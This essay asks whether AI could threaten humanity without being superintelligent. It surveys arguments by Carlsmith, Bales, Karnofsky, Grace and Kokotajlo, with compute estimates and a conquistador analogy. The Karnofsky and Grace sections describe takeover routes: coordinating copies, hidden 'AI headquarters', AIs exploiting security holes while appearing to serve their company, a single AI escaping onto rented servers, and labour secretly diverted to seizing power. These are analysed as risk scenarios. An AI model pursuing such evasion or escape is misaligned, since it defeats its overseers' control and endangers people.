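# Could AI Be Dangerous Without Being Vastly Smarter Than People?

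## What does it mean to call AI dangerous without calling it godlike?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of the harm AI systems could do and how to prevent it. In the worst outcome its researchers discuss, AI ends human control over the future or ends humanity. Most of the well-known arguments for taking that outcome seriously involve an AI far better than people at everything, from physics to politics. Others involve an AI that is better than people at some important tasks and worse at others, or one that only matches people but runs in enormous numbers. If these less capable systems could be a serious threat, the danger would arrive earlier than the better-known arguments imply, and doubts about vastly superhuman AI would not be enough to dismiss it.

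Writers use the key terms loosely. *Superintelligence* has the steadiest meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book of that name made the word common, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Critics sometimes call the same thing "godlike" AI. The meaning of *human-level AI* is less settled. Carlsmith (2021) lists three uses in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy: a system that is in some general way as intelligent as a person, a system that can do anything some given person can do (though it is unclear whether that means an average person or the best one), and a stage of technology at which machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

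A more practical sense is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person could do remotely at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, a professor of entrepreneurship applies nearly this test to decide whether a new model from Anthropic counts as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He points out that the test leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

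A system has a *modest advantage* when it is somewhat better than the best people at some important tasks and equal or worse at others. Such a system is not a superintelligence, and it may not even be human-level AI, since it could be better than anyone at hacking but unable to run a small shop.

### How the all-surpassing mind became the standard picture

The standard picture owes much to Bostrom's book. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) reconstructs the book's central argument in order to attack it. In this argument, greater intelligence would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so the system tries to make itself smarter. The smarter it gets, the better it becomes at doing so. Its intelligence increases rapidly, and it gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Its goals probably do not match human values, so humanity loses. A lead large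 enough to cause a global catastrophe, but not to dominate the world, is called a *major strategic advantage*.

Bostrom puts the middle of this argument as a formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort going into improving it, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If part of the effort comes from the system itself and grows in proportion to $I$, while $R$ stays fixed, then intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall replies that $R$ may not stay fixed, because easy improvements come first and later ones take longer to find. If $R$ also rises in proportion to $I$, growth settles to a steady rate rather than accelerating.

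Benthall then asks how far a system could improve its predictions on its own, since any powerful system would need to predict well. He argues that its calculations can't become more accurate once they are exact, and that its hardware limits its speed. It also has no intelligent way to pick better starting assumptions, because intelligence consists in learning from data, and data has to come from outside. He concludes that fear of this outcome is misplaced and that people should worry about policy on data access and storage.

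Benthall's argument is the clearest version of the claim that the case for concern depends on AI vastly surpassing human intelligence. It works against the scenario of a machine that improves its own intelligence in isolation. But Benthall provisionally grants that a system with a large enough lead in intelligence would determine the fate of the world, and he leaves open how quickly a system could obtain better hardware and data. Developers have been supplying both, and AI has improved without any machine having to rewrite itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the past decade of AI as the conversion of ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance.

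Rendall and his co-authors nonetheless keep the standard picture, in which the danger comes from agents far more intelligent than people, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Public warnings describe the same kind of danger. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, on evidence that "naively implies" the arrival of "extreme superintelligence" within a year, followed by systems that could easily overpower human civilization. The magazine adds that many premises behind such warnings remain hotly contested. A reader who sees only this version could reasonably conclude that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming need not worry about AI.

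### Carlsmith's lower bar

Carlsmith built his argument so that it would not depend on that picture. He puts less weight than earlier writers on runaway self-improvement and on one actor coming to dominate the world. In place of superintelligence he uses a condition he calls *advanced capability*. An AI system has it if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that, done at an advanced level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. (Bostrom has a similar list of "cognitive superpowers".)

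The condition covers only "some" tasks, so the system need not be better at everything. Carlsmith states outright that the condition does not require human-level AI, superintelligence, or AGI. He sets no minimum margin over the best humans, so a modest advantage can be enough. Many smaller systems also count if together they more or less fully automate the tasks in question, so a tool that makes human hackers twice as productive would not meet the condition.

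Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar for advanced capability, so a system that meets it isn't necessarily dangerous. He says he errs on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in aggregate. He treats the condition as closer to necessary for danger than sufficient, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both. What it takes to meet the condition also changes, because the tasks that bring power change with society and technology. In a footnote, he concedes that the broader intuition behind his report, that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is playing with fire, may require fuller automation of human abilities than advanced capability implies. His definition therefore allows for a dangerous AI that is not superintelligent, but doesn't establish that there could be one.

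### Uneven abilities in late 2026

An AI system has *uneven abilities* when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others. Researchers often call this "jagged" intelligence. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) explains that "jagged" describes the boundary between what AI can and cannot do.

METR is best known for charting the *time horizon* of AI models, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. On its original chart that length doubled every four months. In November 2026 METR's staff added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),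 which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models did less well on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training is part of the explanation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as when a scientist picks a new research direction.

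The same unevenness appears within a single model. The professor behind One Useful Thing asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny light-up USB keyboard into a game console. There were no public instructions, as far as he could tell, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on the first try. He also had it do original research on company registration fees, and he judged the design better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

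Fable 5.2 also came first on a test of 200 professional tasks, each of which would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. Google DeepMind built the test with the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 56.6%, which is the average weighted share of the harder requirements it met, not the share of projects it finished. Because the score compares the model with a perfect result, it doesn't show how the model compares with people. METR's comparison with human scorers is better evidence that models do worse than people at some things.

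The strengths in this profile are also open to dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a machine has to be able to grade them, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Even on his reading, current capabilities are "impressive" and the profile remains uneven.

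### Three questions that people run together

Whether an AI is dangerous depends on the answers to three questions. Could it do great harm if a person or its own aims directed it to? Would a person or its own aims direct it to? Would it succeed against people trying to stop it?

Philosophers split the problem in similar ways. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether AI systems would seek power, whether they would obtain it, and whether the result would be catastrophic. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses separate premises for whether people could build an AI capable of disempowering humanity and whether it would try. He infers from these that it would succeed. That follows only if "capable" means capable despite opposition, in which case the capability premise already covers success. Much confusion about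 weaker AI comes from the same inference. A system might have the abilities needed to design a dangerous virus and still have little chance of succeeding against a laboratory that checks orders and a government that is watching.

Most of the debate about how capable an AI must be to threaten humanity concerns the first and third questions. The second is about *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and about deliberate misuse. It depends less on how far the system surpasses people. On Carlsmith's account, an AI that seeks power as a means to its ends must make plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect them. His standard for this understanding is roughly human. The system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. A system could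 meet this standard without being superintelligent, though a superintelligence might meet it more easily.

### Takeover, disempowerment and catastrophe

Answering the third question also requires saying what would count as success. Bales provides most of this account in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. A *takeover* is an event in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. *Disempowerment* is the human loss of power, which can also happen without a takeover. For example, a group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or the world might grow so complex that humans could no longer shape what happens in it.

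Bales uses "power" for whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or useful technology. An AI could gain a lot of power without taking anything from us, just as a researcher who cures cancer can grow rich while making everyone else better off. So the claim that powerful AI would make people powerless needs an argument, and Bales finds that the argument differs for each of three kinds of powerlessness. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes. One kind can occur without another. If AI systems spread across the galaxy and left us the Earth, we might live well and still have no say in most of what civilisation became.

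Bales reasons that AI systems would seek power over people either to use our labour or to stop us from interfering. Very weak systems could not gain that power, while very strong ones would have little use for our labour, and we would pose little threat to them. Domination therefore makes most sense in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Bales does not doubt the claims about either extreme, but he leaves open whether the zone exists. In a note, he adds that AI might have uneven abilities, strong in the respects that let it seize power but weak in others, so that it still benefits from human work.

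None of these losses has to be permanent. A catastrophe is *existential* only if it permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A *recoverable* catastrophe may kill a great many people, but humanity can rebuild afterwards. Carlsmith separates the two in his premises. In one, misaligned systems seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the next, this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and only a further premise makes that an existential catastrophe. An AI could therefore cause a recoverable catastrophe without coming close to causing an existential one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a usable test for whether a catastrophe that leaves survivors is existential. The survivors must have lost their influence over the decisions that matter, and permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Parliaments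 might still hold votes after that point. Heavy reliance on AI does not meet the test as long as people can still change the arrangement.

Some writers instead set a low bar for danger by counting more kinds of loss. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude that people can lose degrees of control through AI "far below the level of superintelligence", even if no AI gains control. On their definition, such losses have long been possible. That seems right, but the definition covers many losses that nobody would call a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a graver version, in which the economy, culture and the state gradually drift away from human preferences. At the extreme, culture changes too fast for people to understand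 it or take part in it.

Bales ends up closer to the critics. He finds the case for radical disempowerment relatively strong if AI systems are radically more capable than people and pursue far-reaching goals without limit. Without those assumptions, he finds it notably weaker, partly because a system that could use force might do better by trading with us, as nations often do. He considers the existing arguments for the assumptions speculative and the question unsettled. But some of the assumptions he lists don't concern intelligence. One is that people will voluntarily hand AI systems a great deal of power, and another is that goal-driven systems will outnumber us.

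## Could AIs no cleverer than people prevail through numbers?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they only ever have roughly human abilities, because they will outnumber us. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He repeated the argument a year later in an interview published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), saying that anyone who doubts the idea of superintelligence can set it aside and the case for extreme concern still stands.

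### From one AI to several hundred million

Karnofsky supposes that a developer finishes training a human-level AI around 2036. Training, the process of adjusting a model until it performs well, takes far more computing power than running the finished model. With as much computing power as it used for training, the developer could then run several hundred million copies of the AI for about a year each.

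That would be over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point. The copies can do paid work and use the money to buy or rent hardware to run more copies. They can also research how to fit more copies onto the same hardware. He thinks a population of billions could follow quickly, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. If a population that large set out to disempower people, it would not need to be cleverer than them to succeed.

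He leaves aside whether AI systems would try to overthrow humanity. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to do so, and to consider only how the fight would go.

### Checking the arithmetic

The number of copies comes from dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy uses in a year:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{training computation}}{\text{computation per second per copy} \times \text{seconds in a year}}$$

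Karnofsky bases his inputs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ operations (an operation is a single step of arithmetic) and that each copy needs $10^{14}$ per second. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8}$$

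This agrees with his footnote, where he calculates that $10^{30}$ operations would run the model for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computation could run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the 5 billion people he counts as working-age.

The result depends on the running cost, which Karnofsky set at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. At her central estimate, with the same training run, the population falls to 32 million. He notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give more copies than his figure, because they also make training more expensive. The result also depends on the choice of a year, which is arbitrary. A developer that trained the AI in three months on its own chips could run four times as many copies at once for as long as the chips lasted, though one that rented the chips would have to pay again to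 run the copies.

The more computation it takes to train the first human-level AI, the more copies its developer can run, so an AI that takes less computation and arrives sooner will start with fewer copies.

Recent figures suggest that a training run on most of OpenAI's hardware would use about $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts that hardware at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. About 44% of it was running models, and delivered roughly $10^{25}$ operations a day. The estimate of $10^{27}$ assumes that the other 56% worked at the same rate and that OpenAI gave all of it to one training run for 90 days. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that training runs can now take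 three months or more. The estimate may be too high, because developers use much of their hardware for experiments, although training may keep chips busier than serving customers does, which would raise it.

Epoch AI estimates that running OpenAI's GPT-5 took 100 to 600 billion operations per *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A copy working at human pace would therefore need between $3 \times 10^{12}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Karnofsky's $10^{14}$ falls inside that range, so this part of his estimate has held up well. With these inputs, the formula gives between about 190,000 and 11 million copies working around the clock. This assumes that human-level AI would need no more computation to train or run than a 2025 model, which could do only some of what people do.

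Epoch AI's own estimate, which leaves out training, is of how many workers OpenAI's hardware for running models could support. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and divides that by the number of tokens in one person's working day. If a token of GPT-5's output is worth a token of human thought, a working day is about 240,000 tokens and the hardware could support 80 million workers. If a working day is measured by the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks, it is 800,000 to 8 million tokens and the hardware could support 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two into a median of 7 million.

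Chan and his co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, apply the same method to AI researchers and get about 20 million. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a range for 2030 so wide that its low and high ends imply very different futures.

| Estimate | Computing power | Cost of one worker or copy | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | $10^{30}$ operations over a year | $10^{14}$ operations per second | 300 million |
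| Same formula, 2025 inputs | $10^{27}$ operations over a year | $3 \times 10^{12}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second | 190,000 to 11 million |
| Epoch AI, by tokens | OpenAI's hardware for running models | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per working day | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, by comparison with the brain | The same hardware | $10^{15}$ operations per second | 100,000 |
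| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's hardware for running models | 500,000 tokens per working day | 20 million (2 to 200 million) |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, for 2030 | 0.01% or 0.1% of available computing power | From a small language model to a full human brain | 60,000 to 400 million |

Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about one for every 700 people of working age. Karnofsky's comparison with the human population therefore applies to a later world with far more computing power, or one in which the growth he predicts has already happened, rather than to what one company could do with the hardware of 2025.

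AI companies report even smaller numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps.) For every thousand researchers, that is about 3,100 agents working an eight-hour day. Since AI companies employ researchers in the thousands, the total is probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands. Most of the gap between that and 7 million exists because Epoch AI counted all the capacity OpenAI uses to serve its customers. The ratio is climbing quickly. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the researchers worked.

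### Does running stay cheap?

Karnofsky's first step depends on models taking far less computation to run than to train. Models have since come to need more computation to run in one respect, because they now write out long reasoning before they answer, and every token takes computation. The number of tokens a job needs is uncertain and accounts for much of the spread in the table. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a poorly measured variable. Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens per working day comes from a benchmark older than the current models. If a model needed 8 million, their figure of 20 million researchers would fall to little more than 1 million.

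Prices give a rough check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing, or $180 per eight hours. OpenAI's figures are somewhat higher. Its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each, so the average was at least $940. Divided among 3.1 agents, that is at least about $300 per agent-workday. A software engineer earning $50 to $100 an hour, Epoch AI's range, costs $400 to $800 for the same eight hours.

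So these agents are cheaper than the people they might replace, but still far from free. At $300 a day, 300 million of them would cost over $30 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's annual capital spending on AI at just under $1 trillion.

The cost of running AI will fall. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of ability has dropped 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But those drops came after a model had already reached the level, and Karnofsky's number is about the *first* human-level AI, when the price would still be high. Its developer could probably not afford to run hundreds of millions of copies just because it had managed to train one. It could still run every copy that earned more than it cost, and that might be a great many if each did the work of a well-paid engineer. The argument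 still holds, but with a slower start and more dependence on its second step, that the copies could earn money.

Hardware also limits that step. Epoch AI notes that companies already spend so much on computing capacity that building it any faster would require dramatic economic changes. In the short run, a fast-growing AI population would have to take over existing chips, most of which probably aren't used for frontier AI, or find ways to run more copies on each chip.

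### More minds and more output

Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of AIs, which matters only if more workers get more done. In a 100-day project, half the time might go to work that extra staff can share, and the other half to waiting for experiments to finish. Ten times the staff would then cut the project to 55 days, and a million times the staff would cut it to about 50.

Chan and colleagues list several limits of this kind for AI research. Extra researchers duplicate one another's work, experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and some tasks are hard to automate. They add that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. On the other side, they argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers as today.

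The available measurements are more favourable to numbers than one might expect. Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality, $A$, as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the amount of research labour and $\beta$ captures how much harder new ideas become to find. The exponent $\lambda$ says what happens when labour increases. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, and below 1 it less than doubles. The average estimate they use, from three areas of AI research, is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6.

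Relying on that number would be unwise, because computing power was growing quickly over the same period and the estimate may credit researchers with gains that came from better hardware. The model also comes from economies that grew a few per cent a year. No one has seen a research field gain 20 million new members, and Chan and colleagues warn that the model may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

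Experience with agents so far is mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, the nine agents shared findings through a common forum and recovered 97% of the performance gap they were trying to close. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. This is good evidence that a group of agents can outperform a pair of people when the agents can see a score for their work. It doesn't show whether nine agents did nine times as well as one. When agents at OpenAI successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of them. An agent that needs a supervisor isn't an independent member of a population, and adding agents doesn't add people to supervise them.

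How much this matters depends on what the AIs are trying to do. Searching millions of programs for security holes and writing to thousands of potential accomplices are both easy to divide among many AIs. Developing a new weapon is harder to divide, like the 100-day project. Large numbers would therefore help AIs more with hacking and fraud than with the technological breakthroughs in Bostrom's version of takeover.

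### Whose side the copies are on

Karnofsky assumes from the start that the copies would act together. He says almost nothing about how, though a footnote adds that they could email one another. Chan and colleagues recount how some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over a makeshift message board in 2026, but shared aims are harder to establish than communication.

There is a decent reason to expect copies of one model to share aims. They are the same program, so if training gave one of them an unintended aim, it gave that aim to all of them. But identical aims can still put copies at odds. If each copy wants *its own* task to succeed, a thousand copies with different tasks are rivals for the same computing power. An aim about the state of the world, such as wanting AI systems in general to be free of human control, would unite them. Models from different companies are not the same program,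 so this reason to expect shared aims doesn't apply to them.

This affects Karnofsky's reply to the most common objection, that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep each other in check. He says that if AIs collectively have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate, all that matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true, but the objector mostly disputes whether AIs would meet those conditions. AIs loyal to a company would count on the human side in that comparison.

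Numbers help whichever side has most of the AIs. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky himself describes a world where safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals. He also imagines huge numbers of human-level AIs doing the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months.

His reply to the objection that AIs lack bodies is better. He argues that people would rightly worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet tried to bring down civilisation using only the internet. AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money by trading. The comparison overstates the AIs' strength in one way, because people on another planet would have their own power supply, while AIs run on servers that humans can switch off.

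Karnofsky suggests that AIs might avoid being shut down by setting up an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers safely. Human allies might rent the property in their own names. Or AIs inside a company might exploit security holes so that they appeared to be working for the company while using its servers for themselves. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, he suggests, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

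Until then, the AIs belong to someone. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk), written for the research group AI Impacts, points out that an AI doing valuable work probably won't receive wages, and that its owners will sell the work and keep the proceeds. If so, the AIs could transform the economy and still have no money of their own.

This is a serious objection to the idea that AIs would build up resources for themselves, but it weakens Karnofsky's argument less than it seems to. In the scenario he considers most likely, humans do most of the work of making AIs numerous, because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave themselves and wait while their owners pay for their numbers to grow. If Grace is right, the AIs would have no wealth of their own, but there would still be many of them. They would also face a difficult extra step, since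 they would have to gain control of hardware that other people own, all at about the same time, or wait until they had somewhere safe to retreat to.

Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of AIs would not solve the problem either. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, there would be spare computing power all over the world, which he describes as "dry tinder everywhere", a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single AI that escaped onto enough servers could copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more servers. This route is more plausible as far as motives go, because it doesn't require millions of copies to agree beforehand. But one AI would have to hack well and stay hidden while it was still weak.

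### How much of the work would be hostile?

Grace also argues that whether a set of AI systems could take over depends on how much thinking they do in total. Systems that together amounted to slightly more than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not, while systems that amounted to a million present-day civilisations probably could. It also depends on how much of that thinking serves the AIs' own goals instead of the ones people gave them, and on how much of that portion goes into seizing power. Grace treats these as empirical questions that the usual case for AI risk doesn't settle.

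Her own example of a great feat of organised thought is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years. Suppose 1% of AI labour went secretly into gaining power. With Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers, that would be 70,000, somewhat fewer than the Manhattan Project had, and they would have to work unnoticed. With Karnofsky's 300 million, it would be 3 million. The 1% is invented, and the real share could be zero. But even 0.1% of the larger population would be 300,000 workers, so as the total grows, people need to be more certain that almost none of it is hostile.

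The rate of growth therefore matters as much as the total. Grace describes a scenario in which AI does a tiny fraction of the world's thinking at first and takes several decades to do most of it, which gives people long practice at stopping AI systems from grabbing power. Chan and colleagues expect faster growth. They estimate that once AI research is fully automated, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the automated research workforce a hundredfold "over months or years". That would turn Epoch AI's 7 million workers into 700 million, more than twice the population Karnofsky began with. People would get some of the practice Grace describes if this growth took years, but almost none if it took months.

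## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show about small advantages?

Karnofsky's argument depends on there being an enormous number of AIs, but in 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher writing for AI Impacts, made a case that requires very few. He pointed to Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, who each defeated much larger powers in the early sixteenth century with between 168 and roughly a thousand European soldiers. He thinks their advantages over the people they conquered were real but fairly small. If so, an AI might need only fairly small advantages over us to defeat us.

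He was answering other researchers who held that nobody could take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. One version, which he calls "the China argument", is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would also have to be far more capable than any single person. This view implies that a modest advantage is far from enough, and he offers the conquistadors as a counterexample. He is not a historian and wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles, though he has since read several histories and stands by it.

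### Three small forces

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. The expedition was illegal, because the governor who had appointed him had changed his mind. On the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people, Cortés fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him.

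The governor then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. While he was away, Pedro de Alvarado, the officer he had left in charge, massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, according to the encyclopedia article *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*. The city then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city with its own reasons to want the Aztecs gone. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors.

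Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was bigger than the Aztec one but was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. He got close to the emperor, Atahualpa, by promising that he came in peace, then killed the emperor's retinue with a volley of gunfire and took him hostage. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for some months before killing him. He then took Cuzco, the capital, with the help of some of the Inca generals, and ruled through puppets. One puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. The Spanish did not control the whole region until 1572.

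Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, so that nobody else could trade there. The states he attacked were richer and more populous than Portugal, they had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Lee de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, dates his main conquests to 1510 (Goa), 1511 (Malacca) and 1515 (Hormuz). Kokotajlo is too generous in saying the plan was complete by 1513, because Albuquerque attacked Aden that year and failed.

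### "Better but not that much better"

Kokotajlo draws four lessons. A small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a minuscule share of the world's resources. It can do so while knowing very little about the place it is invading. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire, and two years later he ruled it. A small force can also win despite infighting, as Pizarro's men did after falling into a civil war halfway through conquering Peru, and with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its opponents'.

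The last of these matters most for a modest advantage, and he supports it with a thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. Technology therefore can't be the whole explanation. Genius can't be either, because it would be too great a coincidence for one small corner of Europe to produce three exceptional commanders in one generation.

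He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, gained from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Their opponents had never dealt with anything similar and often misjudged them. Atahualpa's court, for instance, didn't expect Pizarro to kidnap the emperor when he came as a guest with 168 men.

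The thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the 500 local warriors would have differed from the conquistadors in more than cunning. Cortés told Moctezuma that he was an emissary of Charles V, who he said ruled most of the world. Kokotajlo allows that claims like this may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. Local warriors could not have made such claims, and everyone would have known which city they came from and whom they wanted to fight. Some of the success that Kokotajlo attributes to cunning may have come from the conquistadors being strangers.

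The size of the technological gap is also in dispute. One commenter on the essay quoted a military historian who thinks the armies of the Americas were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. On this account, horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, all much older than guns, were decisive. Lee de Jesus cites another historian, John Guilmartin, who thought the Spanish could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder. If that is right, the Spanish had a large military advantage in Mexico and Peru, which looks small to us only because their equipment was medieval.

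Kokotajlo answers that the Spaniards' technology was still nowhere near godlike. Men in armour could be killed, and powder ran out. The Incas also learned quickly. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight books on the conquests, Dyck (2024) reports that a recent history by R. Alan Covey describes the Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners manufacture gunpowder. So the gap was large at first, but by the time it narrowed, the Spanish already held Cuzco. For AI, this suggests that a temporary advantage can be enough if its holder uses it to take something that opponents can't easily take back.

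### How much did disease do?

Kokotajlo mentioned epidemics only in passing, and readers quickly objected. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that had long circulated in Europe. One critic cited an estimate that such diseases killed 90 to 95% of the population after contact, and argued that the conquests had relatively little to do with technology or strategy. The critic added that smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and that the civil war Pizarro exploited was over the succession.

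Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no such help. In Mexico, he said, smallpox arrived only after Moctezuma was dead and the Spaniards had fled the capital. By then Cortés had talked his way into the city, captured the emperor and found allies. Smallpox then struck both sides, including the Indigenous warriors who made up most of Cortés's army, and he still had to fight a huge force of determined defenders.

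He also argued that disease would not change his conclusion much even if it had been necessary. Suppose that a small force can normally conquer a region 10,000 times its size, and that an epidemic kills 90% of the region's people. If power falls in proportion to population, the force has beaten a region with the power of one 1,000 times its size:

$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9) = 1{,}000$$

That would still be remarkable. But the critic denied that power falls in proportion. A state that loses nine people in ten loses its chain of command, its harvests and its ability to organise anything, so it hardly counts as a state any more. Another reader put the critic's view in numbers, as a loss of perhaps 99.9% of the state's power:

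$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.999) = 10$$

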